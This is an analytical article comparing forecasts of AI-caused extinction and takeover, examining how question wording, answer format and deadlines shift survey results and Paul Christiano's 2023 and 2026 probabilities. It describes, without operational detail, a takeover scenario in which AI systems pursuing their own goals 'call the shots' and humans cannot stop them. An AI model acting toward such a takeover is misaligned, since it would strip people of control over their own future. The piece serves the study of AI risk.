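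The second version is narrower than the first. Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is also extinction caused by AI advances, but the first version also covers cases where someone uses AI to cause extinction while keeping full control of it. The second version should therefore have received an equal or lower probability, yet its median was twice as high. Each researcher saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because AI Impacts found the same two medians in its 2022 survey, with 149 and 162 respondents. A plausible explanation is that mentioning loss of control gives people a story to imagine, which makes the outcome seem more likely.

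The effect is smaller than the medians suggest. People tend to choose round numbers such as 5 and 10 per cent, so a small shift in opinion can double the median. The mean rose by only about a fifth. Still, the effect is a reason to give little weight to a difference of a few percentage points between two surveys. Researchers who answer may also be more worried than those who don't, and only about 17 per cent responded in 2022.

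All three versions combine extinction with disempowerment, so their results aren't directly comparable with the tournament's 3 per cent for extinction alone. The versions without a deadline also include disasters thousands of years away. Adding a limit of 100 years lowered the mean by less than two percentage points, which suggests that most of the researchers who expected a disaster expected it within that time.

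The format in which people give their answers can affect their estimates far more than the event they are asked about. The institute also surveyed members of the public, asking some for a percentage and others for odds such as 1 in 1,000. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5 per cent among those asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million among those asked for odds, about 750,000 times lower. The two versions also gave different examples of probabilities, so the format may not be the only cause. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be weaker among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities, and experts, who mostly had settled views. A reader replied that an effect a thousand times weaker would still be enormous.

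Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is a view about policy and doesn't imply any particular probability of disaster. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought governments should respond in the same way whether the chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying was 1 per cent or 25 per cent. Someone with that view could support a halt while giving a forecast many people would consider reassuring.

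### One forecaster's separate probabilities

In 2023, Paul Christiano tried to clear up confusion about his views by answering several versions of the question. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems built by humans take over | 15% |
| AI systems take over, including later ones built by other AI | 22% |
| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
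| Most people die within that time because of a takeover | 11% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The largest figure is a sum. It includes the 22 per cent for a takeover, 9 per cent for mass death without a takeover, perhaps in a more destructive kind of war, and 15 per cent for other irreversible mistakes, such as creating a permanent dystopia:

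22% + 9% + 15% = 46%.

Christiano could therefore have given 11, 20, 22 or 46 per cent as his probability of "doom" without changing his mind. He warned that the figures were rough, and that he might say 50 per cent one day and 33 or 66 the next, so the difference between 20 and 22 per cent means very little. The fourfold difference between 11 and 46 per cent is larger than this day-to-day variation, and comes from counting more kinds of disaster.

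His 15 per cent estimate for a takeover by AI that humans had built also took account of efforts to prevent one. Without any such effort, he thought the probability would be around 50 per cent, although he considered "no effort" a rather unclear condition.

By late 2026, Christiano had become much more worried about the near future. In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted him as seeing "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. In November, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, but hoped it was lower because governments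 might slow development down.

Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth, as humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. He thought many people might die during or soon after a takeover, but the definition doesn't require deaths. His 2023 definition also required that people had failed to build AI that shared their values or cared a lot about helping them. The newer definition, read literally, omits this condition, so it could include a benevolent AI government.

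*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast published a week after the first lecture, gave a figure for a shorter period. Asked about the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity, Christiano said it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He said the risk would be significantly more than 10 per cent if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that slowed them down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that he was speaking for himself and not for OpenAI's board.

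The headline's "about 10%" is more exact than what he said. Someone deciding whether a probability is closer to 1 or 10 per cent might compare ratios, which puts the midpoint at about 3 per cent, or differences, which puts it at 5.5 per cent.

His one-year and three-year figures also rely on different assumptions, because the 10 per cent allows for some slowing down and the coin flip doesn't. If the risk were the same each year, a 50 per cent chance over three years would imply a yearly chance of

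1 − 0.5^(1/3) ≈ 21%.

This fits his remark that the one-year risk at full speed is significantly more than 10 per cent. He also said that much of the three-year risk comes after the first year, which would put the first-year risk below 21 per cent.

Christiano gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. The 10 per cent forecast allows for the possibility of slowing down, so dividing it by one in three does not give a valid 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would take over.

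Other people's summaries changed the event again. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance that "things end disastrously" at 50 per cent if AI companies press ahead, without mentioning the three-year limit at that point. The subtitle of Wells's article says that AI will probably kill most of us. Christiano did say that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but the most likely cause can still have a probability well below 50 per cent.

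Christiano's estimates of takeover from 2023 and 2026 also rest on different conditions. His 22 per cent in 2023 took account of people's efforts to prevent a takeover, while his 50 per cent in 2026 assumes development at full speed, so the two figures don't show that his estimate rose. The closest match from 2023 is his 50 per cent for a world that made no effort to avoid a takeover. Those conditions still aren't identical, but the clearest change in his views is about timing. He now expects the danger within three years, whereas he previously gave no date for it.

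### Comparing the forecasts

The table lists these forecasts alongside those for Carlsmith's argument. Group figures are medians, and "any AI" means the wording doesn't specify a class of systems.

| Forecaster | Event | System class | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | APS | 2070 | 14% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking | APS | 2070 | 5% |
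| Good Judgment superforecasters, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking | APS | 2070 | 1% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | Any AI | 2100 | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | Any AI | 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Any AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
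| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Any AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | Any AI | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | Any AI | 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Extinction, halved population or very low well-being | Any AI | 1,000 years | 30% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Extinction, halved population or very low well-being | Any AI | 1,000 years | 40% |
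| AI Impacts researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Future AI advances | None | 5% |
| AI Impacts researchers, 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | Future advanced AI | None | 10% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Takeover | Any AI | None | 22% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Irreversibly worse future | Powerful AI | Ten years after it arrives | 46% |
| Christiano, 2026 | Takeover | Any AI | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
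| Christiano, 2026 | Takeover, if development is as fast as possible | Any AI | Three years | About 50% |

When one person or group gave different figures at about the same time, wording explains most of the difference. It accounts for the gap between Christiano's 22 and 46 per cent in 2023, and between the tournament superforecasters' 2.13 and 0.38 per cent. In these cases, changing the event changed the forecast by a factor of roughly two to six. Changing the deadline as well can have a far larger effect, as it did for the sceptics, whose median rose from 0.12 to 30 per cent.

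When people answered the same question, differences in belief explain their different forecasts better than differences in definition do. The tournament's experts and superforecasters gave probabilities of extinction by 2100 that differed by a factor of eight, and the two sides of the adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of about 170. A clearer definition would probably not narrow either gap much.

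Many comparisons mix differences in the question with differences between forecasters. Carlsmith's 5 per cent is 13 times the 0.38 per cent that the tournament's superforecasters gave for extinction. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave 1 per cent for Carlsmith's own event, so a factor of about five remains when the question is the same. The other factor of 2.6 comes from some mixture of differences in event, system class, deadline and panel.

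Some forecasts are so far apart that they must reflect a disagreement about the world, because no plausible difference in wording could reconcile them. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters gave a 0.01 per cent chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030. Christiano's figure for a takeover within a year is about a thousand times higher. The two could in principle be consistent, since a takeover need not kill anyone. But someone who accepted both would have to believe that at most one takeover in a thousand would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, and Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. Four years of AI progress separate the two forecasts, so the comparison shows only that Christiano disagrees with what the superforecasters believed in 2022, and some of them may have changed their minds since.
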